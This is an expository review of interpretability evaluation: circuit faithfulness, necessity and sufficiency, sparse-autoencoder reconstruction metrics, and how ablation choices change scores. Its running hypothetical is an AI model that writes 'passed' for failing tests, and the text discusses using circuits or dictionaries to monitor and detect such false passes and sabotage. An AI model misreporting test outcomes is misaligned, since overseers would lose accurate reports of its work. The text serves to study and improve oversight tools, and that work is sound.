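There were far too many possible sets to check them all. When Wang and colleagues chose sets at random, or removed a whole class of heads at a time, the gaps were small and the circuit looked complete. They then added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could explain why they mattered.

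The minimality test checks whether the circuit includes heads it doesn't need. A head v passes if there is some set K of other heads in the circuit for which removing both v and K gives a clearly different result from removing K alone, measured by |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|. Every head passed, but for some the effect was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete, so testing faithfulness alone isn't enough. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and it was about as faithful as the full one. Removing random sets of heads, or one class of heads at a time, showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, though a search for bad cases found similarly large gaps for both circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but one that is both faithful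 and complete should be close to unique.

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the other name too would confuse the model. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the rate at which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. Inserting a sentence about John had no such effect. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

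### Why 80% and 40% can describe the same circuit

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads took over. The heads that normally supply the answer therefore hardly matter by the necessity measure.

The invented circuit has a milder version of the same problem. Alone, it adds 2.8 to the baseline of 0.5, and the rest of the model adds 2.1. These sum to 4.9, but the full model adds only 3.5. The surplus of 1.4 is the part of the behaviour that the circuit and the rest of the model can each supply alone. This overlap is 40% of 3.5, which matches the gap between the two scores because, with these formulas, sufficiency minus necessity always equals the overlap. The overlap doesn't show whether the other route runs all the time or only becomes active when someone disables the circuit.

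Conversely, if a behaviour needs two groups of components to work together, removing either group destroys it, but neither can produce it alone. Marks and colleagues saw something like this in circuits for subject-verb agreement. Removing only a few features eliminated the model's performance, but reproducing most of it took around 100 features in a small model and 500 in a larger one.

The score that matters most depends on what the team plans to do. If it wants to detect false passes by monitoring the circuit, sufficiency is the more encouraging score. The circuit can push a report most of the way to "passed" on its own, so strong activity there is worth a warning. But sufficiency isn't a detection rate, so the team still has to count how often the circuit is active in sessions with false passes and in honest ones. Monitoring the circuit will also miss any false pass that comes entirely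 from the other route.

For a repair, necessity matters, and even the 40% figure overstates how much removing the circuit would help. Without the circuit, the logit difference is still 2.6, which makes "passed" 13 times as probable as "failed". If the assistant chose between these two words in proportion to their probabilities, it would write "passed" about 93% of the time, compared with 98% before. An engineer who read "40% necessary" as "40% fewer false passes" would therefore expect far too much from the repair. By the same arithmetic, the circuit looks better when it works alone, since a logit difference of 3.3 still yields "passed" about 96% of the time. The team's original commitment was about the share of false passes reproduced, so it should report that share alongside the logit score, not substitute the logit score without saying so.

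Ruling something out is even harder. To treat a report as honest whenever the circuit is inactive, or to announce that removing the circuit has eliminated the problem, the team would need a necessity close to 100% on every kind of input the claim covers. The 2.1 that the rest of the model supplies already refutes both claims. A sufficiency of 99% would not help, because sufficiency doesn't measure what the other components can do.

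Circuits differ greatly in how necessary they are for a behaviour. *S^3martCirc* (2026) compares several methods for finding circuits by removing the circuit each one finds and measuring the drop in accuracy. On indirect object identification in a Llama model, removing the 35-component circuit found by the paper's new method reduced accuracy by 69%. Removing the larger circuit found by an established method, which had about 48 components on average, reduced accuracy by less than 6%.

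### What the 60–80% figure rests on

Barez and colleagues state that a circuit "typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance", but they give no citation and don't say which circuits the range covers.

The word "variance" is also a problem, because faithfulness compares averages, whereas variance measures how much the behaviour differs from one prompt to the next. Suppose the full model's logit difference ranges from 2 to 6 across prompts, with an average of 4.0. Faithfulness would be 80% both for a circuit that always scores exactly 0.7 below the full model, which reproduces all of the variation, and for a circuit that scores 3.3 on every prompt, which reproduces none of it. The survey's framework has a formula for unexplained variance, but it measures how well a reconstruction matches the model's activations, not how much of a behaviour a circuit explains.

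Published scores don't cluster between 60% and 80%. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. The two circuits that Marks and colleagues examined in detail, both for verb agreement across a relative clause, each had a faithfulness of 21%. They had set the threshold for including a feature so that the circuits would be small enough to label by hand while faithfulness stayed above 20%.

That decision explains much of the spread. Most automatic methods rank a model's components or connections by importance and add them from the top, so researchers can usually get a higher score by accepting a bigger circuit. *GKnow* added connections 10,000 at a time until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. Because 80% was the chosen stopping point, the informative number is the circuit's size. The smallest circuits considered contained under 1% of all connections in the study's models,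 and a circuit ten times as large contained under 7%.

Even comparisons of circuit size can lead to different conclusions at different faithfulness targets. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs, again on indirect object identification. At 85% faithfulness, the two models needed circuits of the same size. Above that, the ordinary model's faithfulness curve flattened, and it needed a much larger circuit to get close to full faithfulness. The study uses 85% as the minimum for calling something a circuit, on the grounds that anything lower doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough. By that standard, nothing in the survey's typical range would count as a circuit, and neither would the two examples that Marks and colleagues studied.

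The 60–80% range is therefore best read as an informal impression from experienced researchers. The Mechanistic Validity website calls 70% standard, which is in the middle of that range, but neither figure comes with a derivation, so their agreement is weak support for either. A full curve of faithfulness against circuit size would be more useful than a single score, because readers could look up the score at whatever size they are prepared to examine.

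### Scores that are not percentages

Faithfulness can exceed 1, even though a score like 0.80 looks like a share of something. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for the features that two small models use on sentences that mislead the reader at first. One type begins like "The guitarist knew the song", where the song may turn out to be the subject of a new clause ("was too long"). Another begins like "After the politician signed the bill", where the bill may turn out to be the subject of the main clause. In Pythia-70M, the circuit for the first type had a faithfulness of 0.20, and the circuit for the second had 3.48.

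If these scores were percentages, one circuit would explain 20% of the behaviour and the other 348%. Hanna and Mueller take both scores as signs that they had missed important features. The second circuit produced a preference for one reading of the sentence about three and a half times as strong as the full model's, probably because it lacked many of the features that favour the other reading. As they added features, the score moved unevenly towards 1, and it took many hundreds of features to get close. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the two circuits scored 0.07 and 0.23, and it took over 1,000 features to get close to 1.

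A score can also be extreme when the full model barely shows the behaviour on a prompt. The denominator, m(M) − m(∅), is then close to zero, and dividing by it turns a small difference into a large ratio. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits found on one version of a task against other versions. Its 817 faithfulness values ranged from −0.85 to 2.49, and 125 of them fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

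The way researchers average over prompts can also distort a circuit's score. In an invented example with two prompts, the full model is 4.0 above the baseline on the first and the circuit is 3.2 above it, a ratio of 0.8. On the second, the model is 0.1 above and the circuit 0.5, a ratio of 5. The average of the two ratios is 2.9, but dividing the circuit's total effect by the model's gives 3.7/4.1, or about 0.9. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) favours dividing the totals, and finds that extreme scores on prompts where the model has little effect to explain come from the metric and don't indicate major defects in the circuit. A team that reports "faithfulness" without saying whether it averaged the ratios or divided the totals could truthfully report either figure.

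Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, propose a score that stays between 0 and 1. They wanted to explain a model's answer to a single question, where no averaging can smooth out a small denominator. Their normalized deviation faithfulness measures how far the circuit's result is from the full model's, in either direction:

NDF = 1 − min( |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(baseline)|, 1 ).

The baseline is the full model's score on a corrupted version of the question, with the clue that leads to the answer removed. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model exactly, and 0 if its error is at least as large as the gap between the model's scores on the original and corrupted questions. On three multiple-choice questions about marketing, the circuit that had looked the most impressive, with an old score of 2.15, got a new score of 0.00. The other two went from 1.32 to 0.68 and from −1.57 to 0.00.

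The invented circuit still scores 80%, because it falls short of the model by 0.7 out of 3.5. A circuit that overshot by the same amount and reached 4.7 would also score 80%, instead of 120%. Applying the formula to Hanna and Mueller's averages leaves the 0.20 unchanged and reduces the 3.48 to 0.

The bounded score is safer to compare with a cutoff, but it discards the direction of the error, which can matter more than the size for safety work. If the circuit for false passes promotes them more strongly on its own than the full model does, other parts of the model are suppressing them. An engineer would want to know that before pruning or retraining the model, since a change that weakened the suppression could make false passes more common. It is better to report the raw metric values alongside any normalised score.

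Wu and Barez's focus on single questions also suits a company investigating one incident. For questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they found circuits that contained 1.3% of a model's connections and recovered about 60% of its performance on average. Applying the standard method to one prompt at a time worked less well. With 1,000 connections allowed, it recovered less than half of GPT-2 Small's performance per sentence on indirect object identification, while a single circuit for the whole task recovered roughly 65% across the dataset.

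### Results on a shared benchmark

Scores from different papers are hard to compare when each paper chooses its own task, metric and circuit size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller and colleagues, 2025) standardises all three. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on it. The circuit tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and the organisers score them on test data entrants never see.

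MIB summarises the nine faithfulness values in two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best and faithfulness above 1 counts as an error. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding components that help a model do a task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. A team studying false passes would therefore choose CMD.

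By that measure, the easy tasks are close to solved. On Llama-3.1 8B, the best method had a distance of 0.01 for indirect object identification and 0.00 for arithmetic, compared with about 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits. The best distances were 0.09 for the colour questions, 0.11 for the easier science questions and 0.18 for the harder ones. No method was best on every task, and one of the strongest entries, which discards connections whose effect is inconsistent across samples, had a distance of 0.45 on the colour questions with Llama.

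A low distance can make small circuits look better than they are, because the area covers every size up to the whole model. A method could produce useless circuits at every size below 5% of the model and perfect ones above it, and its distance would still be only about 0.05. The left end of the curve, which shows the smallest circuits, is more useful to people who want a circuit small enough to read.

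The CPR results show how overshooting can look like success. Many values exceed 1, and the highest, for indirect object identification on Gemma-2 2B, is 3.20. The same method has a distance of 0.04 on the same task and model. An area of 3.20 under the curve implies a distance of at least 2.20, so the two tables presumably score differently selected circuits. An entry that averaged the importance scores from four methods had the strongest CPR results overall. Its report, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), claimed the top position on the leaderboard on both measures at the time, but the published table has results for it on only three of the eleven combinations of model and task.

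The most recent comparison, *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), tests a new method called JuntaLearner on twelve combinations. A rival method, MAttr, had the higher CPR, which *Slaying the Hydra* attributes mostly to overshoot. On 1 − CMD, where 1 is perfect, JuntaLearner averaged about 0.76 and MAttr about 0.08. These runs used the public test data and a different kind of circuit, so they can't be ranked against the competition results.

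*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to treating CMD as the better measure because it penalises a method for correctly finding components that work against the behaviour. Including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness and so increases its distance from the full model. The objection has some force if the goal is to rank components by importance. But a circuit that includes the components opposing a behaviour and lacks some of those producing it does behave differently from the model, and a safety team needs to know that.

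Choosing between circuits by faithfulness may also lead researchers to reject the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared how circuits of the same size, found by the same method on different runs, performed on new examples. In some pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score performed worse. Among these misranked pairs in one group, its performance was an average of 11.75 percentage points lower.

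MIB also includes only combinations of model and task in which the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, so its results mostly concern circuits for correct behaviour, whereas false passes are errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits also explain a model's errors, by scoring each circuit on whether it makes the same choice as the model, right or wrong. A circuit that answers correctly where the full model errs would score lower, as it should if the error is what needs explaining. The invented team's metric already works this way, because it rewards the circuit for preferring "passed" on prompts where the honest answer is "failed".

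## Measuring how much of a model's activity a feature dictionary captures

Researchers often build circuits out of dictionary features, as Marks et al. and Hanna and Mueller did. These circuits can't include a feature that the dictionary never learned, and a search through the dictionary for dangerous features would miss it too. Anyone who relies on either method needs to know how much of the model's activity the dictionary leaves out.

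### Explained variance and loss recovered

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations at one place in a model, such as the running total after the twelfth layer. For each token, it takes the list of activations, x, and produces an approximation, x̂. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version as two steps:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The list h contains a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The columns of W_D are the feature directions, and b_E and b_D are learned constants. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most entries of h to zero. The average number of active features per token, called L0, measures how sparse h is.

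Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of a much cruder guess, the average activation μ. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train better dictionaries, defines it as

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²).

For example, if the average squared distance is 50 between the activations and their mean, and 5 between the activations and their reconstructions, explained variance is 90%. A researcher can raise this score by letting more features be active at once, so it means little without the L0. A dictionary with unlimited entries could get a perfect score with only one active feature per token by storing a separate direction for every activation, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that this would give no insight into how the model represents anything.

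Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when it has to work with the reconstructions. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the calculation as three runs over the same text. The first uses the original activations, the second replaces them with the reconstructions, and the third replaces them with zeros. Then

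loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original).

A dictionary that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. The formula is similar to the one for circuit faithfulness, but it uses prediction quality on general text instead of performance on one behaviour. Its baseline causes similar problems.

### How the baseline changes the score

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 and a dictionary raises it to 2.2. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%, and at 2.2 this falls to about 11%. If zeroing the activations raises the loss to 12.0, the dictionary recovers

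(12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 9.8/10 = 98%.

If the ablated loss is only 4.0, the same dictionary recovers

(4.0 − 2.2) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 1.8/2 = 90%.

The dictionary does the same damage in both cases. The 98% looks better because the ablated model is so bad. Its loss of 12.0 is worse than the loss from guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens, which is about 11.5.

The baseline depends partly on where in the model the dictionary is applied. Zeroing the running total after a layer erases everything the earlier layers computed, whereas zeroing one component's contribution usually harms performance much less. Scores from different places in a model are therefore hard to compare. The loss may also differ if the researcher uses average activations instead of zeros.

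The strictness of a fixed cutoff for loss recovered depends on the ablated loss. For example, if a model's original loss is 2.0 and a team requires 95% loss recovered, the loss with the dictionary's reconstructions can be as high as 2.5 when the ablated loss is 12.0, but only 2.1 when it is 4.0. The first case allows five times as large an increase in loss as the second under the same cutoff. Readers can check for this if the team publishes all three losses.

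### GPT-4 with a tenth of the training compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against a baseline that set those activations to zero. They put that figure in a footnote because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a very poor explanation can score high.

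"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" reports that GPT-4, when run with the reconstructed activations at one layer, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would. The substitution therefore undid the benefit of the last tenfold increase in compute.

Both figures can be right, because once a model is good, large increases in compute reduce its loss only slightly. In the example above, suppose the developer needed ten times the compute to reduce the loss from 2.2 to 2.0. The dictionary would then recover 98% of the loss, but the model running with it would have the loss of a model trained with 90% less compute. Most of the drop from 12.0 to 2.0 comes from learning things that even a weak model learns, such as spelling and common phrases. The abilities that distinguish a strong model, including many that concern safety teams, affect the loss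 much less.

The compute figure is also easy to misread. It means that GPT-4 with reconstructed activations has the same average loss as a model trained on a tenth of the compute. The two may still differ in their abilities, and the figure doesn't mean that the dictionary captures 10% of what GPT-4 knows. Calculating it also requires a record of how loss fell with compute for similar models, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. The figure is useful because it expresses the remaining error in terms of compute, which developers pay for, so people are unlikely to dismiss the error as negligible.

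Gao and colleagues also found signs that larger dictionaries would not remove the error entirely. Their curve for reconstruction error against dictionary size fitted the data much better when it included a constant term for error that remains at any dictionary size. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same sparsity.

### How often a replacement model gives the same answer

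That test left all but one layer of GPT-4's original computation in place. A harder test replaces parts of the model at nearly every layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic did this with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of a model's MLPs from their input, so its features can replace that step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the running total at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The team replaced all the MLPs with these features, kept the original attention layers, and called the result a replacement model.

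Their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy tokens, they tested only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the rate on ordinary text might be higher. Like MIB, the test therefore leaves out the model's mistakes.

The match rate was only 50%, even though the dictionary's normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5%, partly because errors accumulate across layers. Each layer of the replacement model receives activations already distorted by the previous replacements, and the transcoder was not trained on such activations. A dictionary of 30 million features trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had a higher reconstruction error of 21.7%, even though it used an average of 235 active features per token, compared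 with 88 for the smaller model.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute the reconstruction error at each layer and add it back as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns. The corrected replacement always produces the same output as the original, so this match is no evidence that the features explain anything. They use two scores to measure how much of the influence on the output comes from features and how much from error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit for each important step whose inputs are mostly features, while the replacement score counts only influence that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. On one example, the cross-layer features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78,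 but only 0.37 for replacement.

They also checked whether the corrected replacement responds to changes as the original does. When they altered a feature, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions in the two models, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, and larger dictionaries were less accurate about the size of the effects. A dictionary that reproduces activations better can therefore be worse at predicting what an intervention will do.

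A search found no more recent published match rate for a replacement model. Reconstruction at single layers has since improved. *Aligned Training* reports better explained variance and loss recovered than standard training at the same sparsity, for three dictionary sizes on each of two small models. These gains do not show how well a full set of replacements would reproduce either model.

### What the unreconstructed part can contain

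Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. This is a poor guide to the direction's effect on the model, because later layers can amplify a small signal. Suppose the invented assistant decides between "passed" and "failed" partly using one direction that contributes 0.05 of a total variance of 50. A dictionary that omitted this direction but reproduced everything else perfectly would have an explained variance of 99.9%. If the direction mattered only on rare inputs, it would probably contribute even less variance.

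Some experimental evidence suggests that errors of the same size can have different effects. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts Wes Gurnee's finding that dictionary errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of equal size did. There was no such gap in later experiments that compared dictionary errors with changes pointing from one real activation towards another. The direction of an error therefore matters as well as its size, and explained variance measures only the size.

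Loss recovered reflects the effect on the model's output, but it averages over every token in a large body of text. For a more specific test, the invented team could substitute the reconstructions on its provoking prompts and measure the preference for "passed" again. Suppose the average logit difference falls from 4.0 to 1.2 with a dictionary whose loss recovered on ordinary text is 98%. The preference has dropped from about 55 to 1 to about 3 to 1, so most of what drives the false passes lies in the part the dictionary missed, and searching the dictionary's features would not have found the whole cause. The team could confirm this by adding the reconstruction error back and checking that the preference returns.

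Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, so its activations must have contained some information that the request was harmful. But when they tried to trace the refusal back through the prompt, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could trace it no further. They thought this unsurprising, since the prompt was so unlike the text the dictionary was trained on. Attackers often write unusual prompts on purpose, however, so a dictionary may be least informative on the inputs that matter most to a safety team.

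Engels and colleagues studied the error, the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to capture, in public dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models. Using a linear formula on the original activations, they predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's size across tokens, depending on the dictionary. They also predicted 15–72% of the variation in the error vector itself, which includes its direction. Both results are much higher than they would be if the error were random noise.

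The predictable part probably includes features that a bigger dictionary would learn, since it shrinks as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers, at a fixed sparsity, the unpredictable part stayed roughly the same size as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. When Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part, the one trained on the unpredictable part left more variance unexplained (59% compared with 54%) and its features were harder to interpret. Still, restoring either part reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to the part's size. They infer that using larger dictionaries may not be the only or best way to explain more of a model, though they are extrapolating when they assume the unpredictable part stays constant beyond the sizes they tested.

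They also found that large dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones. So if a company searches two dictionaries of different sizes for signs of sabotage and finds nothing in either, the second search adds less reassurance than it appears to. But an engineer can compute the error, x − x̂, for each session and treat sessions with unusually large errors as unexamined. This would have flagged the scrambled malware request, although it would miss a dangerous signal that is small.

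### Whether better reconstruction makes dictionaries more useful

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether dictionaries with better reconstruction scores also do better at the tasks people want them for. They compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven types on eight measures. Some measures concern how well single features match known concepts or how easily a language model can describe them. Others involve interventions, such as trying to make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. This works only if the dictionary separates the two facts.

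Reconstruction scores did not reliably predict the other results. The clearest case was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together. At the sparsity levels researchers normally use, it reconstructed activations slightly less well than the leading types but came first on five of the eight measures. Someone who chose a dictionary by loss recovered would have rejected it. Adding more entries, the most common way to improve reconstruction, made most types worse at separating concepts.

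One reason is a fault called feature absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, allowing the dictionary to use fewer features at once. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which might respond to 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. This doesn't make the reconstruction worse, because the specific feature supplies what the general one omits, but an alarm built on the general feature would miss those cases. If the invented assistant's dictionary had a separate feature for tests that time out, its "failing test" feature might stay inactive on timeouts, and an alarm built on it would miss every false pass of this kind.

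The benchmark is limited because it concentrates on two fairly small models and most of its measures need concepts that people have already labelled, which cover a tiny part of what a dictionary contains. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the eight measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for labelled concepts by generating artificial data from features chosen in advance. The dictionaries recovered only 9% of those features. Features may be harder or easier to recover from artificial data than from a language model's activations, so the percentage may not carry over. Researchers can't run the same check on a real model because nobody has a list of its true features.

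In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported the result most relevant to safety. They used dictionaries to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and tested whether a detector would still work on prompts unlike the ones used to build it. The dictionaries did worse than linear probes, which learn a single direction straight from the activations and take much less compute. Because of this and other work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

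This test covered one task with the dictionaries of the time, so the result may not hold for other tasks or newer dictionaries. But detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts is close to what a safety team would want from an alarm. The probes' success also suggests that the activations contained usable information about intent that the dictionary features captured less well. A company that already knows what it wants to detect and has labelled examples should compare any dictionary-based detector with a plain probe before deploying it.

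### Discovery without completeness

Defenders of dictionaries reply that probes can find only what someone thought to look for. A dictionary needs no labels, so it can find a mechanism nobody suspected, even if it doesn't capture everything. Ameisen and colleagues make this case from experience. They acknowledge that their circuits are partial descriptions, but they found interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes. When they strengthened or suppressed the features involved, the original model usually responded as they expected. Such interventions on the original model provide evidence regardless of how much variance the dictionary explains.

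*takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* criticizes the field for judging dictionaries by reconstruction error and loss, but calls it reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions. The post distinguishes this from believing that current dictionaries are already great, and argues that progress is unclear until dictionaries measurably improve some task of real-world use.

The reply is convincing for claims that a mechanism exists. If the invented team finds a feature for looming deadlines that is active during false passes, and suppressing it makes the assistant report failures honestly, a low reconstruction score would not undermine the finding. The team could then collect examples and train a probe to detect the same pattern in ordinary sessions. But the reply does not support a company that wants to call its model safe because it searched a dictionary and found nothing dangerous.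 As with the team that had analysed only 30% of a model's computation, the danger could be in the part the company did not examine.

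## Checking that the score does not come from the method or from chance

The invented circuit scored 80%, which only just meets the cutoff the team set in advance. If the team had switched off the rest of the assistant in a slightly different way, the score might have been 70% or 120%. A worthless circuit might also have passed by luck, especially if the team tried many circuits and reported the best. The team therefore needs to repeat the test with other reasonable ways of switching off the rest of the assistant, and to find out how often a worthless circuit would score as well.

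### Six choices behind an ablation score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviewed seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. It describes each method by six choices.

Granularity is the size of the parts into which the researcher divides the model, such as layers, attention heads, neurons or dictionary features. The component is what the researcher ablates at that granularity, which can be a whole part, a connection between two parts, or a complete path from input to output. Ablating a whole head changes what every later part of the model receives from it, while ablating one connection changes only what one later part receives. Ablating paths is finer still, but it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

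The replacement value can be zero, random noise, an average, or the activation from another prompt. Zeros and noise can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. Averages and activations from other prompts keep it closer to normal, but they remove only the information that varies between prompts. If every session in the invented team's average contains a failed test, the replacement values would still contain the information that a test failed, and a circuit could pass without the components that detect the failure.

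Some circuits also specify token positions, for example when a head is thought to matter only where the assistant writes the result. The researcher can either take these positions into account when ablating or ablate at every position.

The test answers different questions depending on whether the researcher removes or restores information, and whether they do so in the circuit or in everything outside it. The researcher can start from an ordinary prompt and remove information, or start from an altered prompt that lacks the important clue and restore activations from the ordinary one. Removing information outside the circuit is the usual test of whether the circuit is sufficient, and removing it inside the circuit is the usual test of whether the circuit is necessary. Restoring the circuit's activations also tests sufficiency, but less strictly, because the restored signal can spread through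 connections outside the circuit.

### How far one circuit's score moved

Miller and colleagues varied three of these choices for the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to", which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. They show most of the changes in charts but give a figure for the largest in a blog post also called *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

| Choice | Original test | Change | Effect on the score |
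|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Attention heads | Not varied | |
| Component | Whole heads | Connections between heads | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Replacement value | Average over similar sentences | Activations from one other sentence | Falls |
| Token positions | Those the circuit specifies | Every position | Falls |
| Direction | Remove information | Not varied | |
| Set ablated | Everything outside the circuit | Not varied | |

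The rise to nearly 150% is the most worrying result, because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, and ablating connections tests that hypothesis more directly. When they ablated whole heads, they left some connections outside the circuit working. At 150%, the circuit's error is about 50 points instead of 13.

Changing the replacement value made a statistically clear difference when Miller and colleagues ablated whole heads, but not when they ablated connections. Details outside the six choices also affected the score. It rose as they averaged over more sentences, and averaging over only about four reproduced the 87%. They suspect that an average over a few sentences pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while a larger average just erases the information. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

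A circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays worked or failed depending on the replacement value. The original study used average activations. When Miller and colleagues instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit got no answers right, because those activations pushed the model towards the other sport. They didn't consider this a flaw in the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the whole circuit.

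The invented team could make the opposite mistake. If it took replacement activations from sessions in which every test really passed, the activations outside the circuit would already push the output towards "passed", and even an empty circuit would have a high logit difference. Subtracting this baseline would correct the inflated score, but the denominator might then be close to zero.

Ablating whole components can also make a circuit look much better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) compared two ways of testing circuits made up of connections. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues recommend testing exactly what the researcher claims to have found, so the test should ablate connections if the circuit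 is made up of connections, and distinguish between token positions if the circuit specifies them.

For other choices, the right answer depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with tiny models compiled from known programs, so that they know what each part does. One such model computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. It uses one connection only to learn each character's position, and positions are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activations with zeros destroys the information, but replacing them with activations from another input leaves it intact, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the first method. An earlier study had searched for circuits by swapping in activations from other inputs, but compared the results with the circuit defined by using zeros, and its three search methods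 looked weak. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement method for both steps, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

A reader of the blog post argued that any clearly stated question has a correct kind of ablation, and the authors' side agreed in reply. The invented team wants to know what makes the assistant write "passed" after a failure, so it should take its replacement values from sessions with and without failures. It could use either averages or activations from single sessions. Neither is clearly better, so the circuit should meet the cutoff with both.

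### Testing a circuit against an ideal

A score of 80% doesn't show whether the missing 20% is noise or a real difference between the circuit and the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with hypothesis tests. Such a test starts from an assumption and calculates the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the assumption were true. Shi and colleagues rejected an assumption when the p-value was below 5%.

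Shi and colleagues' equivalence test checks whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. If it does, the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows some tolerance, so a circuit fails only if the data show that it scores higher on less than 40% or more than 60% of prompts. The test ignores the size of the difference. For example, a circuit whose logit difference is 3.9 on every prompt where the invented assistant's is 4.0 has a faithfulness of 97%, but it fails because it never scores higher.

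The independence test checks whether the behaviour is located in the circuit. Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and test whether the remaining model's performance is still related to the full model's across prompts. If the assistant without the circuit favours "passed" most strongly on the same prompts as the full assistant, something relevant remains outside the circuit.

The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, which they assume does nothing useful, and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of that path's connections. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than that. Each connection tested is another chance of a false result, so they divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction.

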